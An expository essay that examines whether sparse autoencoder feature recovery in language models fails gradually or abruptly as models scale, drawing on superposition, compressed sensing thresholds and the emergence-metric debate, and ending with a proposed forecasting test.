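# Forecasting whether sparse feature recovery fails abruptly as AI models scale

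## What sparse feature recovery is and why it might fail suddenly

Sparse feature recovery is a way of reading the internal state of a neural network. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The list often has a few thousand entries, and a person can learn almost nothing from the raw numbers about what the model has picked up from the text. Researchers who use sparse feature recovery assume that the list is a sum of fixed patterns of numbers, one for each active concept, and that only a few concepts out of perhaps millions are active at any moment. If they are right, one can try to work backwards from the sum to the concepts.

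Since before language models existed, mathematicians have studied how to rebuild a signal with few non-zero parts from a small number of measurements, a problem known as compressed sensing. They found that recovery almost always works up to a boundary and almost never works beyond it. The usual tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns the list of concepts from examples. Published SAE performance curves look smooth, but it is not known whether SAEs will reach a similar boundary as models grow.

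### Features, directions and superposition

Write d for the number of entries in an activation. A feature is a concept that the network represents, or that researchers assume it represents, such as "this text is in French". Usually they take it to be one direction in the d-dimensional space of activations. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, sets out the standard model, which in one consistent notation reads:

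y = Φx + ξ

Here y is the activation. The dictionary Φ is a table with d rows and n columns, one for each feature. Each column is a vector of length 1 that gives the feature's direction. The code x lists how strongly each feature is active on this token, and all but k of its n entries are zero. The noise ξ is the part of the activation that the features don't explain.

If n were no larger than d, all the feature directions could be at right angles to each other, and reading a feature would be trivial. With more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Storing features this way is called superposition, and the worst overlap is usually measured by the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different feature directions. Levine notes that for any fixed tolerance, the number of directions that fit with overlaps below it grows exponentially with d. There is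 therefore room for many features, but their overlaps cause problems when several are active at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed a toy network doing this. The network is trained to compress n made-up feature values into d numbers and then restore them. Each value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the values by a matrix to compress them, multiplies the result by the matrix's transpose to get n numbers back, adds a bias to each, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU operation). Training penalises squared error, with more weight on some features than on others.

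This network had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The reason is a trade-off between the error from leaving a feature out and the interference that storing it adds to the others. The ReLU removes much of that interference. When a single feature is active, any feature whose direction points away from it gets a negative reading, which the ReLU correctly sets to zero. Rarely active features seldom coincide, so the remaining interference adds little error. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) has since made part of this argument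 rigorous by proving upper and lower bounds on the toy network's error that are tight when features are very sparse.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon's five features, numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, lie 72 degrees from their neighbours and 144 degrees from the others. The inner product is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for non-neighbours, so the coherence is 0.81. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction. In Levine's example, features 1 and 2 are active at strength 1, so reading feature 1 returns 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2.

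The same arithmetic for other combinations gives this:

| Active features (strength 1) | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads 3 | Reads 4 | Reads 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 1.62 | 0.50 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off at 0.4 correctly identifies the active features when one feature or two neighbouring features are active, although with two the estimated strengths are too high. When features 1 and 3 are active, the same cut-off wrongly marks feature 2 as active and misses features 1 and 3.

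A better decoding method would not help much in that third case. The sum of directions 1 and 3 is 0.62 times direction 2, so the activation is identical to the one feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.62. A method that prefers the explanation with fewer active features will pick the wrong one. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker case with three directions 120 degrees apart. A ReLU reads any single feature perfectly, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, so no method can distinguish them from no features being active.

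Real activations have far more than two dimensions, so the interference is milder. The reading of any feature is its true strength plus one overlap term for every other active feature, plus noise. If strengths stay between −1 and 1, the overlap terms add up to at most kμ, as Shi and colleagues note. The Welch bound keeps μ above roughly 1/√d when n is much larger than d. For d = 4,096 that is about 1/64, so even with the best possible spacing, by the time 64 features are active the kμ limit is as large as the maximum feature strength and no longer guarantees a useful reading.

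But the guarantee assumes the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up. For randomly placed directions they mostly cancel, and typical interference is closer to √(k/d), or about 0.16 with 100 features active at full strength in 4,096 dimensions. It increases gradually with k, without a sudden jump. This formula is only a rough guide, because trained networks do not place their directions at random and their features tend to occur together.

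### Whether real models do this

Some researchers doubt that superposition explains much about real networks, at least at the level of neurons, the individual units inside a layer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, including Cammarata, misread its best-known examples. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

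The pattern is less clear across model sizes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, counted how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If neurons were the features, k would grow with model size.

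None of this removes superposition from the residual stream, the running vector that a language model's layers read from and write to, and a common place to train SAEs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Counting neurons supports at least the part about the residual stream. A large language model has many more neurons across all its layers than its residual stream has dimensions, so even if every neuron served a single function, the directions along which they write would have to overlap. If Cammarata's view is right, failed feature recovery would matter less, because researchers could study the neurons directly and skip the recovery step.

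### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation y, multiplies it by a learned matrix, adds a bias and applies a simple non-linear rule. Out come M numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each of those numbers by a learned direction and adds up the results:

z = σ(Uy + b), ŷ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the learned dictionary, and z is the SAE's estimate of the code. In the original design σ is a ReLU, and training adjusts U, D and the biases b and c to minimise

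‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to total activity. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. The researcher chooses the width M, so it is weak evidence about n. Shi and colleagues mention a 34-million-entry dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million entries ever fire.

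The penalty has a known defect: it rewards the SAE for understating the strength of features that really are active. Much of the design work since has gone into choosing the active entries some other way. Shi and colleagues describe these main variants:

| Variant | How it selects active entries |
|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Keeps every positive score; the penalty pushes most scores to zero |
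| Gated | Decides which entries fire separately from how strongly, and penalises only the firing path |
| JumpReLU | Learns a cut-off for each entry, with a penalty on the number of active entries |
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the largest scores for each token |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest scores across a batch, so that the number can vary between tokens |
| Matryoshka | Selects like BatchTopK, but smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also rebuild the activation |

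The number in TopK is a setting that may not match the network's k. The Matryoshka design targets absorption, in which a specialised entry fires in place of a general one in some contexts where the general one should fire. In tests on features for the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B, it cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

All six encoders make a single pass. The classical alternative is an iterative solver, which solves each activation separately. It starts with every feature at zero, compares the activation this implies with the real one, adjusts the strengths to reduce the difference, shrinks small values to zero, and repeats until nothing changes. For the pentagon with features 1 and 2 active, such a solver (with a weak enough penalty) can correct the 1.31 by finding that strengths of 1 and 1 reproduce the activation exactly.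 An SAE has only one matrix and one cut-off with which to find the strengths. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, meaning that the encoder is trained once and then approximates the solution for each later activation with little compute. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the approximation is exact only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. A standard SAE encoder is a very restricted function.

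It is hard to say how much this hurts recovery. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, with a million features and 100 active at once, a sparse solver needs about 920 dimensions and a purely linear reader about 20,000. A typical width of 4,096 lies between the two. Both estimates are rough because they come from scaling formulas with the unknown constant set to one. An SAE also fits neither category, because its cut-off makes it non-linear and its single pass makes it weaker than a sparse solver.

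Shi and colleagues trace one argument for the SAE to earlier SAE work, which held that a network's own layers cannot run an iterative solver, so the network may be unable to use features that only a solver can read. Nobody had tested this argument when it was first made.

### Two things to recover

So far we have assumed that the feature directions, Φ, are known. Finding x in that case is called code recovery, and the theorems of compressed sensing are about this problem. Researchers studying a real language model don't know Φ and must also work it out from activations, which is called dictionary recovery. An SAE attempts both at once.

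Levine summarises the classical theorems on dictionary recovery, which show that if codes are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough, the data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its columns. Network features co-occur, which breaks the second condition.

An SAE can reconstruct its input well without achieving either kind of recovery. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with known features, some of which appeared only alongside others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary. The learned direction closest to a true one typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with it, below the 0.95 required for a match.

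Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the two failures separately. An iterative solver recovered the codes almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, but it did not fix the SAE's failure when given the SAE's dictionary, so the learned directions were the bottleneck in their experiments. A forecast based only on the code-recovery threshold could therefore mispredict where recovery fails.

### Gradual decline or collapse

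If we train an SAE on each of a series of increasingly large models, recovery could get worse with model size in two quite different patterns.

In a gradual decline, interference increases slowly, weak features blur before strong ones, and every test score falls. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) has a result that looks like this. With a learned dictionary on synthetic data, the correlation between recovered and true features was about 0.86 with one feature active, and it fell notably as the number of active features (k) rose. But the experiment tried only three values of k, too few to distinguish a gradual decline from an abrupt one.

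In a collapse, recovery stays nearly perfect until k, n or d crosses a threshold. The pentagon example may help explain why. There, a solver that looks for the sparsest explanation replaces features 1 and 3 entirely with feature 2, rather than getting them slightly wrong. In high dimensions with random directions, nearly all combinations of active features start to fail this way at about the same k, so overall recovery drops abruptly.

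Elhage and colleagues noticed a parallel in their toy network, where the best way to store a feature also jumps as sparsity changes. They called the resemblance suspicious but didn't explain it. The resemblance may be only verbal, because their jumps are in how a network arranges its features, while the compressed-sensing threshold is about whether an outside observer can read them.

Average recovery could also decline gradually even if each feature fails abruptly, because different features could fail at different points. Elhage and colleagues suspected a similar effect in training, where the smooth curves of large models may be many small jumps added together.

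Anyone who inspects a model's features for signs of deception needs to know whether a method that worked on the last model will work on the next. If feature recovery declines gradually, they will have some warning, because the results get slightly worse with each model. But recovery could also collapse after a run of good results, and they might not notice because reconstruction error could still be low.

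## Stating the question so that it can be answered

Whether feature recovery fails abruptly as models scale depends on which quantity counts as recovery, what scale means, and how steep a drop counts as abrupt. Two people who agree about every experiment can still make opposite forecasts if they define these terms differently.

### What to measure

On synthetic data, researchers know every true feature because they created it. The most direct measure of recovery there is the matched fraction. To compute it, researchers pair each true feature with a learned direction of its own and find the share of pairs whose cosine similarity reaches a cutoff. Plascencia set the cutoff at 0.95 and counted a run as a full recovery only if all 256 features reached it. The cutoff matters a lot. In one setting, about 23 of the 256 features had a learned direction at cosine 0.90 or better, but only about one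 reached 0.95.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) needs no cutoff, but researchers use the name for two different calculations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues correlate the strengths in the SAE's code with the true strengths across many activations, then average the correlations under the most favourable pairing. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a public benchmark built on synthetic activations, instead averages the cosine similarity between paired directions. An SAE with perfect directions and a bad encoder would score well on the cosine version but badly on the correlation version.

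Another problem with the cosine version is that it averages over only as many pairs as the smaller dictionary has entries. The benchmark recommends SAEs with 4,096 entries for data with 16,384 features, so even an SAE with a perfect score would have no entry for three-quarters of the features.

| Measure | Calculation | Needs the true features? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched fraction | Share of true features paired with their own learned direction at or above a cosine cutoff | Yes |
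| MCC, correlation version | Average correlation between paired learned and true strengths | Yes |
| MCC, cosine version | Average absolute cosine between paired directions | Yes |
| F1 | Combines precision (how often an entry is right when it fires) with recall (how many of the feature's appearances it catches) | Yes |
| Normalised reconstruction error | Mean of ‖y − ŷ‖², divided by the variance of y | No |
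| Loss after substitution | Rise in the language model's prediction loss when ŷ replaces y | No |

The last measure is how much worse the language model's next-token predictions become when the researcher replaces one layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction. This and reconstruction error are the only measures in the table that work on a real language model, and an SAE can score well on either and still recover features poorly.

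Researchers therefore also use proxies. In sparse probing, they train a simple classifier on one or a few SAE entries to detect a labelled attribute, such as the language of a text. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran several proxies on the same SAE with new random seeds. For the steadiest kind of sparse probing, a difference of 0.004 between two single runs was enough to rule out seed noise at the 95% level. A proxy called targeted probe perturbation needed a difference of 0.083 at one common setting, where its average score was 0.094, so even if recovery collapsed completely, the drop in score would barely exceed seed noise.

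### What to vary

Scale could mean the size of the language model, the width of the SAE, the active count or the amount of training data. The same method can look robust as one of these grows and fragile as another does.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied several of them on synthetic data. When they gave an iterative solver the true dictionary and raised d relative to n, recovery jumped to nearly perfect at a critical ratio. When they raised k, the solver got worse only gradually. But in that experiment they also raised d to match the theoretical requirement, so they moved along the threshold without crossing it.

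The amount of training data also affects recovery. With 100 features, a classical dictionary-learning method's correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 when the number of samples increased from 100 to 1,000. In another experiment, the same method's correlation fell to about 0.3 as the number of features, n, grew to 10,000. Because k was 10 and the training set stayed at 5,000 samples, the average feature appeared about 500 times when n was 100 but only five times when n was 10,000. Some of that decline may therefore come from a shortage of examples rather than overlap between features.

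Width is a different sort of axis, because changing M leaves the language model exactly as it was. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives the standard formula for reconstruction loss, which in this notation is:

L(M, k) = A(k) · M^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Here k is the SAE's active count, not the network's, and B is the floor that remains however wide the SAE becomes. The formula is smooth in M regardless of the data it is fitted to. A good fit is evidence against an abrupt failure within the range of widths tested on that one model, but it provides little evidence about larger models.

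Model size is the axis that matters for this forecast, but it is also the messiest, because d, n and k may all change with it and only d is known. Synthetic experiments can vary the three one at a time, but applying the results to real models requires working out how d, n and k change together as those models grow.

### How a cutoff can create a cliff

Suppose that five successively larger models give slightly worse dictionaries. In each, the cosines between learned and true directions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the mean slips by 0.01 from one model to the next. (The numbers are invented.)

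| Mean cosine | Share of features at 0.95 or above | Share at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.96 | 84% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.94 | 16% | 100% |
| 0.93 | 2% | 99.9% |

The matched fraction collapses at a threshold of 0.95 but shows no collapse at 0.90, even though the underlying change is small and steady. A test that requires every feature to match is stricter still. With 256 independent features, even the best of these models would pass it only about 0.3% of the time.

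The same problem is central to a dispute about what language models can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, the score is roughly p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%.

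"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abrupt gains can come from the choice of metric, using arithmetic problems and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Accuracy on long answers rose sharply at the largest model, but a score that counted wrong tokens improved steadily on the same outputs. The paper also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics.

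Schaeffer and colleagues' most relevant experiment for SAEs used small autoencoders that compress and rebuild photographs. As the compressed layer got larger, the average squared error fell smoothly. They then defined a new score, the share of images with an error below a cutoff, and for some cutoffs the autoencoders suddenly seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images. Matched fraction is the same kind of score, but it applies the cutoff to cosine similarity instead of error.

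Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove all jumps are artefacts. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training and replaced accuracy with continuous scores, including the probability of the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply once pre-training loss fell below a certain point. These results were plotted against loss rather than parameter count, which is another reason to state the horizontal axis. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sharp changes in several continuous statistics at the same stage of training that are not visible in the ordinary loss curve.

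In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to the replacement metric. If the right answer to a sum is 9724 and the model writes 2724, counting wrong digits records one small error, though the answer is off by 7,000. The objection is fair, and it also applies to features. If a monitoring tool stops working below cosine 0.95, its users face an abrupt failure at that point, even though nothing abrupt happened inside the SAE. But a forecast of abrupt failure in the SAE itself should use a continuous measure, or at least show that the failure is still abrupt when the cutoff changes.

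The survey also describes an argument by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that no performance curve, smooth or jagged, can settle whether an ability is emergent without evidence of a mechanism. This requirement is easier to meet for sparse recovery than for language-model abilities, because compressed sensing supplies a mechanism and predicts in advance roughly where an abrupt failure should occur. A drop at the predicted place would be much more convincing than one found by searching through curves afterwards.

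### A working definition of abrupt

One existing measure of abruptness is the emergence score, which Schaeffer and colleagues took from earlier work. It divides the gap between the best and worst results by the median change between neighbouring models, and is negative when performance declines. They treated scores above 100 as possible emergence. Berti and colleagues think this threshold is too strict, because four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an emergence score of only 8.5.

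The score has worse problems for this purpose. A straight line through 101 models scores 100. When most of the curve is flat, the score depends on tiny differences within the flat part. For example, recovery of 0.90, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20 scores −70, but changing the third value to 0.899 makes the score −700. The formula also ignores how far apart the models are in size.

A more usable definition states the size of the drop and the range of scale. Let R(s) be a continuous recovery measure at scale s, rescaled so that 0 is the score of an untrained SAE and 1 is perfect recovery. Recovery fails abruptly at s if both of these hold:

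R(s) − R(2s) ≥ 0.5 and |R(s/2) − R(s)| ≤ 0.1

Failure is abrupt if recovery falls by at least half of its full range within one doubling, after a doubling in which it hardly changed. The definition includes the earlier doubling because the practical worry is failure without warning. A power-law decline cannot qualify, because recovery falls less with each doubling. The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1 are judgement calls, and readers can substitute others if they do so before seeing the results.

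The rescaling matters most for proxies. In Chanin's audit, the steadiest probing test had an accuracy of 0.763 with one SAE entry. If guessing has an accuracy of 0.5, total failure would lower the raw accuracy by only 0.26, so a raw drop of 0.5 could never happen.

A doubling works for d, n, k, M or the number of training samples. For parameter count, a factor of eight is more sensible, because a model with twice the width and twice the depth has about eight times the parameters. Testing for a drop within that range still requires models of reasonably close sizes. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The last two differ by a factor of 26, so a drop between them could be abrupt or gradual.

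### How an average can hide a cliff

The opposite mistake is to miss a real cliff because averaging across tokens hides it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the number of active features per token has a median of 60 and that its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of tokens then have between 36 and 99 active features. Suppose also that recovery is perfect up to some limit k* and fails completely above it, which is the sharpest cliff possible for each token.

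The share of tokens that fail is the part of the bell curve above ln(k*/60)/0.5 standard deviations:

| Limit k* | Standard deviations above the median | Share of tokens that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.83 | 3% |
| 100 | 1.02 | 15% |
| 60 | 0 | 50% |

Only the ratio between the limit and the median matters, so a rising median has the same effect as a falling limit. With k* fixed at 150, doubling the median from 30 to 60, then 120, then 240 raises the failing share from below 0.1% to 3%, 33% and 83%. Average recovery falls by 3 points, then 30, then 50. The last drop is about large enough to count as abrupt, but recovery had already fallen by 30 points in the doubling before it.

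Changing the starting point doesn't change the result. After a doubling that lowers average recovery by no more than 0.1, the next doubling lowers it by at most 0.45, so the average never meets the definition, even though recovery fails abruptly for each individual token. The margin is small, however. If active counts varied slightly less, with a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the drop could reach 0.57 and would meet the definition.

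The remedy is to group tokens by their number of active features and report recovery for each group. This is easy on synthetic data, but on a real model the true number is unknown, and the SAE's own count is a poor substitute if the SAE may be failing. In this example, the tokens with the most active features fail first, which an average of 97% doesn't show.

Averaging over training runs can hide a jump in the same way. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small language models that differed only in their random seed and found that they clustered into successes and failures, even under a continuous error score. The average can improve smoothly as the share of successful runs grows, even though individual runs jump. Berti and colleagues add that the experiments on synthetic tasks used 200 to 250 models at each scale, far more than in a typical SAE study. SAEs may vary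 less between runs, since the final losses of the 20 seeds in each of Plascencia's settings agreed to three decimal places. Still, reports should show the individual runs as well as their mean.

### A question with resolution criteria

A forecasting question needs a test that a stranger could run and score. The example below uses the Chanin and Garriga-Alonso toolkit, which lets users change any part of the synthetic data. It tests how well a trained SAE recovers the dictionary as the number of active features rises, with d and n fixed. The result can't settle what happens in language models, where nobody knows the true features, but it would show whether a trained SAE's recovery fails abruptly at all.

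Some settings deliberately differ from the standard benchmark. Every feature fires equally often and independently, so the number of active features stays close to its mean (within about 8 either way for most tokens when the mean is 64) and averaging can't make an abrupt failure look gradual. The SAE has as many entries as there are features, so a high score can't hide missing ones. The range of k includes the point where theory predicts that recovery will fail, which is near k = 70 for an iterative solver with the true dictionary. This estimate comes from the rule d ≥ 2k ln(n/k), which Barin-Pacela and colleagues found consistent with their experiments.

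The test needs little compute. On the standard benchmark, a run with a 4,096-entry SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre chip. The 55 runs needed here use SAEs four times as wide and might take a few days on the same chip.

| Item | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Question | With d = 768 and n = 16,384, does dictionary recovery fail abruptly as k rises from 8 to 256? |
| Data | Feature directions from the public benchmark model; hierarchy and correlations off; each feature fires independently with probability k/n |
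| Values of k | 8, 11, 16, 23, 32, 45, 64, 91, 128, 181, 256 (two steps make a doubling) |
| SAE | BatchTopK with M = 16,384, its own active count set to k, 200 million training samples, five seeds for each k |
| Measure | Cosine version of MCC, averaged over seeds, with 0 set to an untrained SAE's score and 1 to perfect recovery |
| Resolves "abrupt" | The measure falls by at least 0.5 over some doubling of k, after changing by at most 0.1 over the doubling before |
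| Resolves "gradual" | The measure falls by at least 0.5 between k = 8 and k = 256, but no doubling meets the test for "abrupt" |
| Resolves "no failure" | The measure starts at 0.6 or higher and meets neither test above |
| Resolves "never recovered" | The measure is below 0.6 at k = 8, whatever happens afterwards; this outcome overrides the others |
| Source and deadline | The first public report with code that follows these settings, by 31 December 2027; void if there is none |

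## Computing the threshold when the feature directions are known

Suppose a researcher already has the true dictionary Φ and only needs to recover the codes. This is the easiest version of the problem, because having to learn the directions too can only make it harder. It is also the version for which mathematicians have proved that recovery fails at a threshold.

Even with a fixed dictionary, the threshold depends on the decoder, the method that turns an activation into a code. An iterative solver can handle many more active features than a single pass through an SAE-style encoder, and the two may fail differently.

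### Recovery by ℓ1 minimisation

When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many codes reproduce any given activation. The natural choice is the code with the fewest active features, but searching for it directly is hopeless. There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to pick 100 features out of a million. The standard alternative is ℓ1 minimisation, which looks for the code with the smallest total strength:

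minimise Σ|zᵢ| subject to Φz = y

This problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently. But it uses total strength as a stand-in for the number of active features, and minimizing total strength can select the wrong features. In the pentagon example, the solver replaces features 1 and 3 (total strength 2) with feature 2 alone (total strength 0.62).

To rule out such confusions, the dictionary must keep sparse codes apart. If two codes with k active features give the same activation, their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and Φ sends it to zero. So, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain, Φ must not send any non-zero vector with 2k or fewer entries to zero. The restricted isometry condition is a stronger version of this. It requires Φ to roughly preserve the length of every such vector:

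(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Φx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

The number δ is the distortion. Levine states the main theorem: if δ is below 1/√2 (about 0.71), ℓ1 minimisation exactly recovers every code with k active features. An earlier version by Emmanuel Candès required δ below √2 − 1 (about 0.41). Cai and Zhang later raised the limit to 1/√2, the highest value for which the theorem holds.

The condition allows a distortion of 71%, but it has to hold for every set of 2k features at once, which is impractical to check for a large dictionary. Mathematicians can show that a random dictionary almost certainly satisfies it once d is at least a constant times k ln(n/k). With the constant set to one, a million features and 100 active, this gives the figure of about 920 dimensions mentioned earlier. Ten times as many features would add only 230 dimensions, whereas doubling k would nearly double the requirement.

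The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A dictionary can violate it for a few sets of features while the solver still works on almost every code, so the condition can't be used to find the point where the solver usually starts to fail.

### Where the solver fails

David Donoho and Jared Tanner calculated that point for random dictionaries, and researchers often call it the Donoho–Tanner transition. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues later proved in *Living on the edge* (2013) that a sharp transition must occur there and gave a general geometric reason.

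Their argument starts from the fact that the solver fails if some change to the true code leaves the activation unchanged without raising the total strength. The changes that leave the activation unchanged form a subspace with n − d dimensions, and the changes that don't raise the total strength form a cone.

Two randomly oriented flat subspaces share a direction once their dimensions add up to more than n. Amelunxen and colleagues showed that cones behave in nearly the same way if their dimension is measured by a "statistical dimension", S. S is the average squared length of a random Gaussian vector after projection onto the cone. For a flat subspace, S equals the ordinary dimension. The solver therefore starts to fail when (n − d) + S exceeds n, or equivalently when S exceeds d.

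For ℓ1 minimisation, S is very close to n·ψ(k/n), where

ψ(ρ) = min over τ ≥ 0 of { ρ(1 + τ²) + (1 − ρ) ∫ (u − τ)² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) du }

and the integral runs from τ to infinity. The strengths of the active features don't appear in the formula. Only their number matters.

With a million features and 100 active, the formula puts the threshold at about 1,310 dimensions, though the error bound in Amelunxen and colleagues means the true value could be as low as 1,110. If the solver also requires strengths to be non-negative, as most SAEs do, the same method gives about 1,200. The simpler rule behind the test proposed earlier, d ≥ 2k ln(n/k), gives 1,840, so it overestimates the dimensions needed at this size. For that test, the simpler rule predicted that the solver would fail near k = 70. The exact curve gives about 117, which is still well within the test's range of k.

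All of this assumes that the feature directions are random. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009), a follow-up by Donoho and Tanner, reports millions of trials in which several different kinds of random matrix had the same thresholds. This suggests that how the random directions are generated matters little. It is weaker evidence about a trained network, because training may give related features similar directions.

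### How sharp the transition is

Amelunxen and colleagues also prove a bound on the width of the transition. The solver succeeds at least 99% of the time when d is at least 7√n above the threshold, and at most 1% of the time when d is at least 7√n below it. Since √n grows more slowly than n, the transition narrows relative to the threshold as n increases. For example, if a tenth of all features are active, the threshold for 10,000 features is about 3,290 dimensions and the margin is 700, or 21% of the threshold. For a million features, the threshold is about 329,000 and the margin is 7,000, or 2%.

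This bound is too loose to be useful for language models. With 100 active features out of a million, it gives a threshold of 1,310 dimensions, plus or minus 7,000. The true transition is surely much narrower, because simulations show that its width shrinks when codes are very sparse, as a more detailed version of the theorem predicts. If the width is closer to the square root of the threshold, it would be a few dozen dimensions.

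Under the theorem, only exact recovery counts as success, and an all-or-nothing score like this can make a gradual decline look abrupt. The theorem doesn't rule out a solver whose errors are still small just past the threshold.

An approximation from statistical physics can fill this gap, and it predicts the same threshold. For n = 1,000,000 and d = 4,096, the threshold is at about k = 373. If every active feature has strength 1, the approximation predicts that the solver's squared error will be roughly 65% of the squared length of the true code at k = 400, and 80% at k = 450. The error rises continuously from zero, but fast enough that the failure would count as abrupt even on a continuous measure. It should rise more slowly with a mix of strong and weak features, since the solver would lose the weak ones first.

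### Noise and faint features

Real activations also contain noise, which makes it impossible to recover the code exactly. A classical guarantee, also due to Candès, limits the damage. If the restricted isometry condition holds and the noise has length at most e, the solver's code x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C₁e + C₂r/√k

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and r is the total strength of all features outside the k strongest. The second term covers approximate sparsity, in which many features are slightly active instead of exactly zero.

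This guarantee shows that small amounts of noise do small amounts of harm, but not how the harm grows near the threshold. The result that a cone behaves like a flat subspace of dimension S gives a rough answer. Recovery then resembles fitting S unknown numbers to d noisy measurements by least squares, which multiplies the squared length of the noise by S/(d − S). For n = 1,000,000 and d = 4,096:

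| Active features (k) | Statistical dimension (S) | Squared error, as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,310 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 2,400 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 3,400 | 4.9 |
| 360 | 3,980 | 33 |

By this estimate, noise doesn't move the threshold, but the error starts to grow before k reaches it. If the noise has 1% of the squared length of the signal, the error is about 5% at k = 300 and 33% at k = 360. Someone who tracked the error closely would have a little warning, but the failure would still meet the working definition of abrupt. The estimate assumes a well-tuned solver and features much stronger than the noise.

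Faint features are harder to handle. In an invented example, 100 features are active at strength 1 and another 10,000 at strength 0.01. The faint ones have a total strength of 100, so r/√k is 10, which equals the length of the strong part of the code. The guarantee is then no better than guessing that nothing is active. But if the faint features point in unrelated directions, their sum has a squared length of only about 1, compared with 100 for the strong ones, so they act like 1% noise and do little harm.

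The description that fits a real model depends on how its faint features line up. The value of k also depends partly on the cutoff chosen between active and faint features, and the threshold calculation is very sensitive to k.

### Reading each feature with one inner product

The simplest decoder takes one inner product for each feature. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied what is lost by decoding this simply. They separate two claims that researchers often merge: that a network stores features as directions, and that a linear probe can read those features back.

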